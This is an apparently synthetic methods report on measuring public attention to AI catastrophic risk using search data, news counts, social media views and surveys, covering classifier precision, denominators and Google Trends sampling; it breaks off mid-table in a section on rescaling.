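# Measuring Public Attention to AI Risk with Search, News, Social Media and Survey Data

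## What counts as public attention to AI risk

Public attention to AI risk is how much people and the media focus on possible harms from artificial intelligence at a given time. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers, campaigners and journalists infer it from things they can count, such as web searches, news articles, social media posts, Wikipedia visits and survey answers. They use the results to argue that the public has become aware of the dangers of AI or has lost interest in them.

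How much attention the public appears to pay to AI risk can depend on the measure used. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and over 150 million by September 10, according to Forlini (2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which tracks answers to an open question, 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem that month, the same share as in August.

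Both numbers can be right. They differ partly because Gallup began its September interviews on September 1, a week before the post, and partly because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, anywhere in the world, so one person can account for several views. PBS reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg at one point treated views as accounts, but the view count doesn't support either claim.

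The larger reason is that reading a post takes seconds and doesn't require setting other concerns aside, whereas Gallup's respondents have to think of technology unprompted, in competition with everything else that bothers them. In September, 30% of them named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. A person could read Coxon's post, worry a great deal about it, and still tell Gallup "inflation". Other issues still came first in late October, when *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

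### Attention, awareness, concern and belief

Claims that the public "cares more" about AI risk run together several things that can move separately.

**Attention**, which political scientists also call salience, is how much a subject occupies people or media at a given time, whatever they think of it. Surveys can measure it by self-report. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 people, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" A count of Google searches for "AI extinction" measures attention through behavior. Neither measure records what people think of the subject. Someone who searches for Coxon's post to mock it adds as much to the search figures as someone who is terrified by it.

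**Awareness** is narrower and means that a person connects AI with human extinction without a prompt. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has asked samples of 300 US adults to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts respondents as aware if they list AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they list only "technology", which is too vague. The aware share was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a 2026 survey. The group calls its method rough and says that some answers contradict each other, so it puts little weight on the 34% and more on the rise. With 300 respondents, sampling error alone is about five points either way, which is too small to explain the rise. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain a nearly identical question.

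Giving respondents a list of options changes what such a question measures. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has tracked how many Britons pick "robots/artificial intelligence" when they can choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Only 5% did so in 2016, and the share jumped in 2023. The series is useful and longer than the Observatory's, but because the list mentions AI, it measures how people rank AI once reminded of it, not awareness in the sense above.

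**Concern** is how worried people say they are when asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The 27-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much concern rose, because it is much easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, YouGov's own comparison of 2023 with 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, which makes a 27-point rise across the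 whole country unlikely.

Concern questions are also ambiguous. Of two respondents who think extinction very unlikely, one may answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, and the other may answer "not very concerned" because the odds are so low.

**Belief in a given probability of catastrophe** is a person's estimate of how likely catastrophe is, which AI researchers call p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. It adds that people inside a lab may use such a number as shorthand for deep uncertainty, while almost nobody outside would board a plane at those odds. People who give the same estimate can therefore differ widely in how concerned they are.

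Polls usually measure belief in coarse terms, such as whether extinction is likely, and such a belief can have little connection to attention. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters held the belief without ranking AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. Among voters who expected extinction, then, roughly 7% ranked AI in their top two, though rounding makes this figure uncertain by a few points. Voters who expected extinction therefore seem hardly more likely than voters overall to treat AI as a leading political issue.

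### AI risk and catastrophic AI risk

In this report, "AI risk" covers any harm that people attribute to AI, including job loss, bias, fraud and catastrophe. Catastrophic AI risk is the part that involves mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is its most extreme form.

The distinction matters for measurement because most worry about AI is about other things, such as job loss. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by relying too much on AI for thinking, at 56%. Saad (2026) found that 27% of U.S. workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In a YouGov survey about technology generally, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation, and 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human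 race.

An indicator that combines these subjects will mostly track the everyday ones. Lichtenberg describes how opposition to data centers, much of it about electricity bills, hardened during 2026, and argues that this opposition prepared the audience for Coxon's post. A count of articles on the harms of AI would have risen that year even if no journalist had written about extinction. Campaigners may deliberately draw more attention to everyday harms than to extinction, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public, links political salience to harms to jobs, relationships and mental health.

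Catastrophic risk covers more than "rogue AI". Axios lists engineered biological weapons among the paths to catastrophe, along with systems that escape their makers' control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A search only for stories about rogue AI would miss a large part of what people fear, including some catastrophic risks.

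### What each indicator records

An indicator is a measured series used as a proxy for attention. Many indicators are **trace data**, the records people leave by acting online, such as searches, posts and page visits. Trace data arrive quickly and do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they rarely show who acted or why. Surveys are slower and depend on respondents' memory and honesty, but pollsters know whom the sample is meant to represent and what respondents were asked. News counts are a third kind of indicator. They record what journalists publish, so they measure media attention, which public attention may not follow.

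| Indicator | Act it records | Whose act | How often available | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article counts | Publishing | Journalists and editors | Daily | 2010s for most online collections; 19th century for some newspaper archives |
| Google Trends | Searching | People who use Google | Hourly to monthly, depending on the period requested | January 2004 |
| Posts on Reddit and X | Posting | The minority of users who write | Continuously, where the platform grants access | 2005 (Reddit), 2006 (X) |
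| View counts on X | Reading, or at least scrolling past | X users worldwide | Continuously, as a running total for each post | December 2022 |
| Wikipedia pageviews | Reading | Visitors to an article | Daily | July 2015 in the current series |
| Most-important-problem question | Answering, unprompted | A sample of US adults | About monthly | 1930s |
| Open question on causes of extinction | Answering, unprompted | A sample of US adults | Irregularly | December 2022 |
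| Questions that name AI as a threat | Answering, prompted | A sample of adults | Irregularly | 2016 (Britain) |

Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country has by far the longest history of the surveys. Gallup has asked it since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, according to History News Network's *What Do You Think Is the Most Important Problem Facing This Country*. *Gallup's Most Important Problem Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023) describes a research version that sorts the answers into fixed policy topics by year and quarter. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI itself is rare, according to Our World in Data. The two recurring YouGov series it relies on cover the automation of jobs and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but not catastrophe.

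These starting dates limit what the data can show about past waves of attention. A wave is a period in which an indicator rises clearly above its earlier level and later falls back or settles. The relevant waves date from 2014–15, spring 2023, 2025 and 2026. For 2014, there is little data on the general public beyond search data, news archives and Gallup's question. The current Wikipedia series begins in mid-2015. The Observatory's open question, the only measure of awareness in the table, started a few months before the 2023 wave, so no one can compare awareness in 2023 with awareness in 2014.

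### Counts and shares

Any of these series can appear as a raw count or as a **volume share**, which is the number of items on the subject divided by all items in the same source and period. The two measures can change differently. Suppose that a news archive holds 10,000 articles from January, of which 100 discuss catastrophic AI risk, and 20,000 from June, of which 200 do. The count doubles but the share stays at 1%, so editors gave the subject the same proportion of their coverage in both months. The count may have risen because the archive added newspapers in the spring or because the newspapers it already had began to publish more.

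The number of items about AI risk better measures how much material on the subject is in circulation, while their share of all items better shows whether the subject gained attention relative to others. The share is usually safer for comparisons over years, because archives and platforms grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

The trend also depends on the choice of denominator. Suppose the same archive has 500 articles on AI of any kind in January and 2,000 in June. The number of articles on catastrophic risk doubles and their share of all news stays flat, but their share of AI coverage falls from 20% to 10%. An analyst could accurately report an increase, no change or a decline, depending on which measure they used.

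Not every source provides both counts and shares. Google Trends reports only a rescaled share of searches, not the number of searches. X shows total views for each post but not for the whole platform, so Lichtenberg's comparison of Coxon's post with Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI, which had 6.1 million views, uses raw counts. Changes in X's traffic probably can't explain the gap of more than sixteenfold between the two posts, but a twofold gap between posts made years apart would mean very little.

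## Separating catastrophic risk from AI in general

Counts and shares both depend on which items the analyst decides are about catastrophic AI risk. An analyst can read all of fifty articles, but 100,000 require a classifier, which is any rule that selects items automatically, such as a list of search terms or an instruction to a language model. Every classifier makes mistakes, and when AI news is growing quickly, the rising number of wrongly included items can by itself look like a surge of interest in catastrophe.

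Three numbers describe those mistakes. **Precision** is the fraction of selected items that are about the subject. **Recall** is the fraction of items about the subject that the classifier selects. The **false-positive rate** is the fraction of items *not* about the subject that it selects. When the subject is rare, most of the selected items can be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 5%, because that 5% is a share of the much larger number of items not about the subject.

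### Building and testing a classifier

1. Write a definition before counting anything. For catastrophic AI risk as defined earlier, it should cover any article that discusses the possibility, including those that dismiss it. The definition also has to settle hard cases, such as a virus designed with AI to cause a pandemic (in), a military drone that kills one soldier (out) and a passing joke about the Terminator (either, as long as the rule stays the same every year).
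2. Draft two lists of terms. A broad list, with words such as "AI", "chatbot" and "machine learning", selects the AI stories. A narrow list picks out the catastrophe stories among them.
3. Draw a random sample from *all* the AI stories and label it by hand. A sample of only the stories that the narrow list selected would show how many of those are wrong, but not what the list missed. Two people should label independently, without seeing the classifier's answers.
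4. Compare the labels with the classifier's selections and compute precision, recall and the false-positive rate.
5. Read the mistakes, change the terms or the instruction, and test again on a fresh sample. Terms that an analyst has adjusted to fit one sample will do better on that sample than on the rest of the archive.
6. Repeat the test in every period that the analysis compares, because both the news and its vocabulary change.

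Labeling takes the most work because stories about catastrophe can be rare. If they make up 2% of AI stories, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them. A classifier that finds 18 of the 20 has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 97%. Analysts can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of labeling by sampling more heavily from the groups of stories most likely to be about catastrophe, then weighting the results to reflect each group's real share.

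### Why obvious search terms fail

A search for "AI risk" matches stories about bias, fraud and job loss, as well as risky investments in the business press. Searching for the two words separately is even less precise. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched a decade of the *Wall Street Journal* for articles that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 forms of words such as "threat", "fear" and "crisis". The search matched 7,787 of 387,051 articles, which Shen sorted into 18 topics with a statistical model. Shen then read the 20 most typical articles in each topic, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an additional reviewer.

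Only 165 of those 360 articles (46%) seriously discussed any harm from AI. One of the others reported Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. It mentioned AI as background to an earlier acquisition, and the threats in the story had nothing to do with AI. Another, about Harvard's endowment, described government threats to universities and mentioned AI at MIT in passing. Shen deliberately read the most typical articles in each topic, not a random sample, so the 46% doesn't estimate precision for all 7,787 articles. It still suggests caution in using such a search to measure attention to catastrophic risk, since only some stories about harm are about catastrophe.

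A search for "AI safety" also matches stories about self-driving cars, children using chatbots, and cameras that watch for accidents on building sites. The term appears in the names of institutions too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so a count of "AI safety" in British newspapers could have fallen that year even if journalists had covered the institute exactly as before.

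Journalists call AI an "existential" threat to newspapers, Hollywood or a company's profits as well as to humanity, so the word is less specific than it looks. Searches of long archives can also pick up its older meaning. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, quotes a journalist who observed that "existential" used to suggest personal angst and now refers to the fate of the planet.

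Nerlich's article, on the University of Nottingham blog *Making Science Public*, also shows how punctuation can make a count ambiguous. On June 8, 2023, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for 'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence', and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005. Without brackets, that query has two possible meanings:

- 'existential risk' AND (AI OR 'artificial intelligence') selects articles that mention existential risk together with either name for AI.
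- ('existential risk' AND AI) OR 'artificial intelligence' selects every article that contains the words "artificial intelligence", whatever it is about.

Nerlich almost certainly got the first, because the same search of UK newspapers returned only about 200 articles, and British newspapers published far more than that mentioning artificial intelligence between 2007 and 2023. Lexis search tools also normally process OR before AND. Many other databases process AND first, so anyone using one of them to extend the series would have to add a pair of brackets to the query to avoid a vast and meaningless increase.

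Even with brackets, the query is imprecise. It matches an article that calls climate change an existential risk and mentions AI ten paragraphs later. It also misses relevant stories. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which hundreds of executives and academics signed, contains the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI", so a news report that used only the statement's wording would not contain "existential risk".

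### How the vocabulary moved

Search terms that capture one wave of attention to AI risk can miss the next. When Cambridge academics set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it a center for "Terminator studies", according to Nerlich. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Elon Musk's warnings from those years compared AI to nuclear weapons and to "summoning the demon". By 2023 people were talking about extinction and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nerlich had previously seen "alignment" used only about car tires. Coxon's 2026 post spoke of "gambling with our lives", a phrase that a search for "existential risk" or "extinction" would miss.

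Newer terms have their own unrelated uses:

| Term | Use that concerns catastrophe | Other material it matches or problem it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI far beyond human ability that people can't control | Company divisions such as Meta Superintelligence Labs; cheerful product forecasts |
| p(doom) | A person's estimate of the odds of catastrophe | Some search tools ignore the parentheses and look for "p doom" |
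| Rogue AI | Systems that act against their makers' wishes on a large scale | Film plots; a delivery company's chatbot that swears at customers |
| Loss of control | Humanity permanently losing the ability to direct AI | Car crashes; boardroom fights |
| Alignment | Making AI systems pursue intended goals | Tires, planets and diplomacy |

It is better to combine the terms from all periods into one list and run it on the whole archive than to add each new term in the year it becomes popular, because part of any increase would then come from the growing list. It is also better to measure the list's recall separately in each period. If recall was 60% in 2015 and 90% in 2026, a constant number of catastrophe stories would appear to grow by half.

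### When more AI news looks like more alarm

Suppose an archive contains 100,000 AI stories from one year, of which 2,000 are about catastrophe. A classifier for catastrophe stories has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The next year, the number of AI stories doubles, but the number about catastrophe stays the same.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories | 100,000 | 200,000 |
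| Truly about catastrophe | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of these) | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (5% of the others) | 4,900 | 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 6,700 | 11,700 |
| Precision | 27% | 15% |

The number of flagged stories rises by 75%, and the entire increase consists of false positives. The classifier is unchanged, but it has more stories about chips, homework and data centers to misclassify. AI coverage tends to grow in the same months that people claim alarm about AI is growing, so this error will often be in the direction the analyst expected.

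If the analyst knows the two error rates, simple algebra can remove the false rise. Let *N* be the number of AI stories, *C* the unknown number about catastrophe, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The number of flagged stories, *F*, is the correct ones plus the wrong ones:

*F* = *rC* + *f*(*N* − *C*)

Solving for *C* gives

*C* = (*F* − *fN*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is (6,700 − 5,000) / 0.85 = 2,000 for the first year and (11,700 − 10,000) / 0.85 = 2,000 for the second. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

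The correction is unreliable when the subject is rare. In the first year, the analyst subtracts 5,000 expected errors from 6,700 flagged stories, so a small mistake about the error rate has a large effect on what remains. If the analyst estimates the false-positive rate from 1,000 labeled stories, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Across that range, the formula gives anywhere from about 400 to about 3,500 catastrophe stories. With a false-positive rate of 7%, it gives a negative number.

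The formula also fails when the error rates change between periods. If journalists start to use "existential" about jobs and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 6% in the second year, the classifier flags 13,680 stories. An analyst who still uses 5% would calculate about 4,300 catastrophe stories and wrongly report that coverage had more than doubled. The formula also can't help if recall is no higher than the false-positive rate, because the classifier is then no better than chance.

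Labeling a sample of the flagged stories in each period is usually a better use of the same effort. The analyst multiplies the number of flagged stories by the measured precision and divides by recall, which for the first year gives 6,700 × 0.27 / 0.9, or about 2,000. With only 300 labeled stories, sampling error in precision would leave a range of about 1,600 to 2,400, much narrower than before, although uncertainty about recall would widen it. The analyst can't reuse the first year's precision for the second, because the doubling of AI news alone lowers it from 27% to 15%.

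### Word lists and human readers

Word lists take little effort to use, readers can inspect them, and anyone with access to the same archive can repeat the search. They are often the only option when a database returns counts without the text. Their weakness is that they match words regardless of what the sentence means.

For this reason, many researchers use a word list only as a first filter. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched large news collections, one of which holds 674 million articles, for more than 100 AI terms. They then used a language model to identify which of the matching articles described an AI risk. The word list has to be broad because the second stage, which removes irrelevant articles, can't recover any that the list missed.

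RiskNet wasn't designed to measure attention to catastrophe and would still be a poor way to do so. Its core records are incidents, so an article needs an identifiable actor, a type of incident, an AI system and a time or place. Zhang and colleagues set aside expert commentary, policy analysis and ethical debate as "discussion-level" reports. Nearly all coverage of human extinction from AI would fall into that category, because no such event has happened.

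The first long history of AI coverage relied on human readers, who can judge meaning. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) started with more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each of the more than 8,000 remaining paragraphs. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. They also marked specific hopes and concerns, including the loss of human control over powerful AI. Fast and Horvitz used paragraphs because workers who read whole articles too often missed the relevant passage.

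They then had to decide how many workers must agree. To find out, they checked the paragraphs that at least one worker had marked as expressing concern about military uses of AI:

| Votes required | Precision | Recall among paragraphs with at least one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

The researchers accepted a label if at least one of the three workers chose it, because many concerns were rare and a stricter rule would have discarded too many mentions. Loss of control had only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. The 100% recall in the first row is guaranteed, because the researchers didn't look for paragraphs that all three workers had missed. They ran this check only for military uses, so the precision of the loss-of-control labels is unknown.

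Fast and Horvitz mainly found that the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. To see whether this held outside one newspaper, they trained a statistical classifier on the labeled paragraphs and applied it to Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The trend was similar, and 80% of the posts selected in a test of 100 were classified correctly. The Reddit evidence is only suggestive, because the series is short and the classifier learned from the newspaper's vocabulary.

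### Language models as coders

Language models can classify text by its meaning in volumes too large for a team of people to read. Two 2025 studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the harms that journalists attribute to AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covered 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covered six: the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. In both studies, the model picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarized each negative effect in a sentence, and assigned each sentence to a category of risk.

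| | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles with usable text | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles with a negative effect | 16,312 | 12,385 |
| Risk categories | 12, including existential risk | 7, with none for existential risk alone |
| Hand-labeled test of the categories | 1,060 summaries | 300 summaries |
| Average F1 (precision and recall combined; 1 is perfect) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
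| Category closest to catastrophe | Existential risk, 7.2% of articles with a negative effect | AI system safety, failures and limitations, 19.1% |

The two samples overlap heavily. Both contain English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that the researchers found through GDELT, a database of online news, and both lack most paywalled articles. The six-country study therefore doesn't independently confirm the other.

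In the 27-country study, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk. Allaham and colleagues reported those six because GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the hand-labeled examples in each. Among all 12 categories, existential risk ranked ninth, with 1,647 of 47,731 summaries, though the labels in several of the other categories were poor.

GPT-4o did fairly well on existential risk, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 95%. This implies that it found 36 of the 38 examples in the test and wrongly added 12 others, a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. Even at that low rate, applying the correction to the full set reduces the 1,647 summaries to about 1,160. That figure is rough because it rests on only 12 false positives. The 95% recall applies only to summaries, so it doesn't account for articles that the model had dropped earlier or summaries that left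 out the passage about extinction.

The published instructions define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, which is almost word for word the definition of another category. But the human coders' definition refers to human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Either the published version contains a copying error, or GPT-4o relied on the category's name instead of the definition. Anyone reusing the method should correct the definition and repeat the test.

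The category is also narrower than catastrophic AI risk, because help with building chemical or biological weapons was classified as content safety, alongside hate speech and sexual images.

The six-country study has better scores but is less useful for this purpose. Its broad categories are easier for a model to label correctly, but they don't show how much attention a rare subject gets. They come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that merges published lists of AI risks. The system-safety category combines AI that pursues its own goals with AI that makes ordinary errors, and mass-casualty weapons are in another category that also includes scams. Allaham and colleagues found that in the US, system-safety stories in left-leaning outlets tended to be about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The 19.1% therefore can't serve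 as an estimate of attention to catastrophe, or even as an upper limit.

Sorting whole topics into categories can hide catastrophic risk more thoroughly. Shen found 18 topics in the *Wall Street Journal* and matched 14 of them to the same MIT categories by comparing their vocabulary. None matched the system-safety category, although Shen's examples of relevant articles include one about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction.

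Newer models still need testing against human coders, who don't always agree with each other. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies describe AI risks, let GPT-5.2 assign several risks to each passage. It measured agreement between two coders as the number of risks both chose divided by the number either chose. Agreement averaged 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but the disagreement between people leaves some doubt about the labels. The passages came from company documents, and an average over many kinds of risk can hide poor results on a rare one, so a study of catastrophic risk in the news needs its own test.

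For a series that runs over several years, the analyst should also record the exact model version, as Allaham and colleagues did, and the instruction given to the model. If a newer model replaces the old one partway through, the analyst should use it to relabel the earlier years, because differences between the models can otherwise be mistaken for changes in the news.

### Choosing the denominator

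Once the numerator is sound, the analyst still has to choose what to divide it by. Catastrophe as a share of *AI coverage* shows how often journalists bring up catastrophe when they write about AI. Catastrophe as a share of *all coverage* shows how much room the subject takes up in the news as a whole, and this is closer to attention in the sense used here. The second share is the first multiplied by AI's share of all coverage:

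catastrophe / all news = (catastrophe / AI news) × (AI news / all news)

Fast and Horvitz measured interest in AI as a share of all *Times* articles, and concern about loss of control as a share of AI articles. Both shares had risen since the 1980s, the second threefold, so concern about loss of control must have grown more than threefold as a share of all *Times* articles.

Catastrophic risk's share of AI stories can also fall while its share of all news rises. In Shen's data, articles with both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, roughly a 25-fold increase. If all AI coverage grew about that fast, catastrophe could have fallen to a tenth of its former share of AI stories and still more than doubled its share of the newspaper.

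The 7.2% in the 27-country study is calculated from a third denominator, articles that report a negative effect of AI. The articles counted in that 7.2% make up about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles in the study. The researchers collected only AI articles, so the share of all news can't be calculated from their data.

Dividing by AI coverage doesn't cancel the classifier's errors either. In the example with the doubled archive, the true share of catastrophe stories falls by half, from 2% to 1%. The share the classifier flags falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%, so an analyst would miss most of the decline.

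What counts as "AI coverage" also changes over time. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, point out that the term "AI" keeps gaining meanings as entrepreneurs and journalists use it to attract attention. On social media alone, it can refer to a recommendation algorithm, an automated account or a subject of conversation. As more stories about phones, banks and football mention AI in passing, the denominator grows and the share of AI stories that discuss catastrophe shrinks, even if journalists who write about AI itself discuss catastrophe as often as before. Restricting the denominator to stories mainly about AI avoids this but adds a second classifier to test.

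## Using Google Trends to track search interest

Google Trends is a free service that charts how often people search for a word or subject. It calculates every figure from that term's share of all Google searches in the same place and period, and users cannot choose a different denominator.

### How Google makes the index

Google explains in its guide to the data that it uses a sample because processing every search would take too long. Silk's *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* puts the sample at about 10% of searches. Google divides the sampled searches for a term by all sampled searches from the same place and time. It then scales the results so that the highest point becomes 100 and rounds them to whole numbers.

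Let *k*(*t*) be the number of sampled searches for a term in period *t*, and *n*(*t*) the number of all sampled searches. The term's share is *s*(*t*) = *k*(*t*) / *n*(*t*), and the index is

*I*(*t*) = round(100 × *s*(*t*) / *s*max)

where *s*max is the highest share that any term in the comparison reaches during the chosen window.

Suppose that searches for "AI extinction" double in a year while all Google searches grow by 25%. The term's share of searches grows by a factor of 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, so an index of 50 becomes 80. If searches for the term had grown by only 10%, the index would have fallen from 50 to 44, even though there were more of them. Growth in total searches is a current concern. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

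Google also leaves some searches out. Terms with few searches appear as 0, and repeated searches by the same person within a short time don't count, so someone who looks up AI extinction ten times in one evening may count only once. Google filters out queries with apostrophes and other special characters, which probably removes searches for "p(doom)" typed with parentheses. It also excludes searches that its own AI products run in the background, and it adds small random fluctuations to the data to protect privacy.

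Two other features of the site can mislead journalists looking for a headline number. The "Trending now" page gives approximate search counts, but only for subjects that are trending, so it can't show a subject's search history. The list of rising queries marks some terms "Breakout", which means growth of more than 5,000%, according to the Google News Initiative training course *Google Trends*. A term that almost nobody searched for before can grow that much with very few searches.

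### Choosing the term, place and period

An analyst first has to choose between a search term and a topic. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) explains that a term matches any search that contains its words, in any order and with other words around them. The term AI risk, for example, also counts searches for "credit risk AI software". Quotation marks restrict a term to the exact phrase. A topic groups different spellings and languages, so "Munich", "München" and "Monaco di Baviera" all count toward the same city.

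Google recommends using topics where possible. This is good advice for AI in general but less so for catastrophic risk, because Google decides which searches belong to a topic and doesn't publish its method. Analysts can't measure precision by labelling a sample of searches, as they can with newspaper articles, because nobody outside Google can read the searches. The nearest substitute is the list of related queries, which shows what else people searched for in the same session. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020) describes a similar problem outside AI, a Dutch search term whose unintended meaning was more common than the intended one.

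For catastrophic risk, several exact phrases joined with plus signs usually work better. Trends adds their searches together, so the combined series is less likely to fall below Google's minimum volume, and it can include the terms used in every wave of interest from the start.

The choice of country matters because "worldwide" data cover only Google searches, and Google's share of searches varies widely by country. According to market figures in *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022), Google handled about 87% of searches in the United States and 92% in Britain in June 2022, but under 4% in China. A worldwide series for an English phrase also changes as more people in other countries go online. Data for a single country are easier to interpret and can be compared with surveys of the same population. Data for states and cities contain far more zeros and noise.

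Google Trends gives less detail for longer time windows. It switches to weekly figures for windows longer than nine months, and to monthly figures beyond about five and a quarter years, according to *Utilizing Dynamic Time Warping for Pandemic Surveillance* (2025). Monthly figures flatten short surges. If a term gets five times its usual share of searches for one week, that month's average only about doubles. Time zones can also shift a surge by a day, since charts of 30 days or more use Coordinated Universal Time. A search for Coxon's post made in the United States on the evening of September 8 would appear under September 9.

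The last choice is what to compare the term with. Google suggests common searches such as foods, celebrities or the weather, which give a sense of scale. But all terms in a comparison are scored relative to the most popular one, whose peak is set to 100, so rare terms can end up with single digits or zeros. *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) compared three subjects and found a score of 73 for cybersecurity, 61 for AI and 3 for cyber risk in February 2021. The paper concluded that the world seemed more interested in securing computer systems than in the risks of connecting them. The scores don't support this, because "cyber risk" is mostly a professional's phrase, and people who worry about such risks are more likely to search for "phishing" or "hacked account". A rounded score of 3 could also mean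 anything from 2.5 to 3.5, which is too imprecise for tracking changes over time.

### Sampling noise and repeated downloads

Google Trends uses a sample of searches, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. The relative error from sampling is roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of sampled searches for the term. The error is about 1% with 10,000 sampled searches in a week and 20% with 25. At the smaller size, an apparent rise from one week to the next can easily be due to chance.

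For very rare terms, the chart may contain only noise. After the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, people shared screenshots that seemed to show searches for the attacker's name in Israel, Iran and the US before the attack. Google told Silk that spikes in such terms may not reflect any actual searches. The biostatistician Jacques Raubenheimer explained that scaling a series with almost no searches to a maximum of 100 magnifies its noise, and advised distrusting any chart that stays at zero and then suddenly spikes. A chart of "AI extinction" for a small US state would probably have the same problem.

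The usual remedy is to download the series many times and take the average. According to Djorno and colleagues, Google stores each result for 24 hours, so repeating a request within that time returns the same numbers. An analyst can wait a day between downloads, or shift the start or end of the window slightly, as *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* recommends. Averaging four independent samples halves the sampling error. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021), averages of seven samples for "GDP Growth" correlated at 0.95 with one another in the US and 0.92 in Brazil.

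Studies of Google Trends' reliability disagree mainly because they examine terms and places with different search volumes. Myburgh downloaded data on 421 topics in 30 countries twice, about six weeks apart, from a related Google service for health researchers. For 2019 to 2021, the typical correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96. But *Reliability of Google Trends* found that the day of download could substantially change the apparent relationship between searches and COVID-19 infections in Italian regions. National data for fairly common terms are probably stable enough to date a large wave of search interest. For rarer terms, analysts should report how well repeated downloads agree, as *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* advises.

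### How a new peak hides an old wave

Rescaling causes a different problem, which averaging can't fix. When search interest in a term reaches a new high, Trends recalculates every earlier value relative to that high. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is realistic for a term that one news event made famous.

| Period | Searches per 10 million | Index, window ending in 2025 | Index, window including 2026 |
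|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 1 | 2 | 0 |
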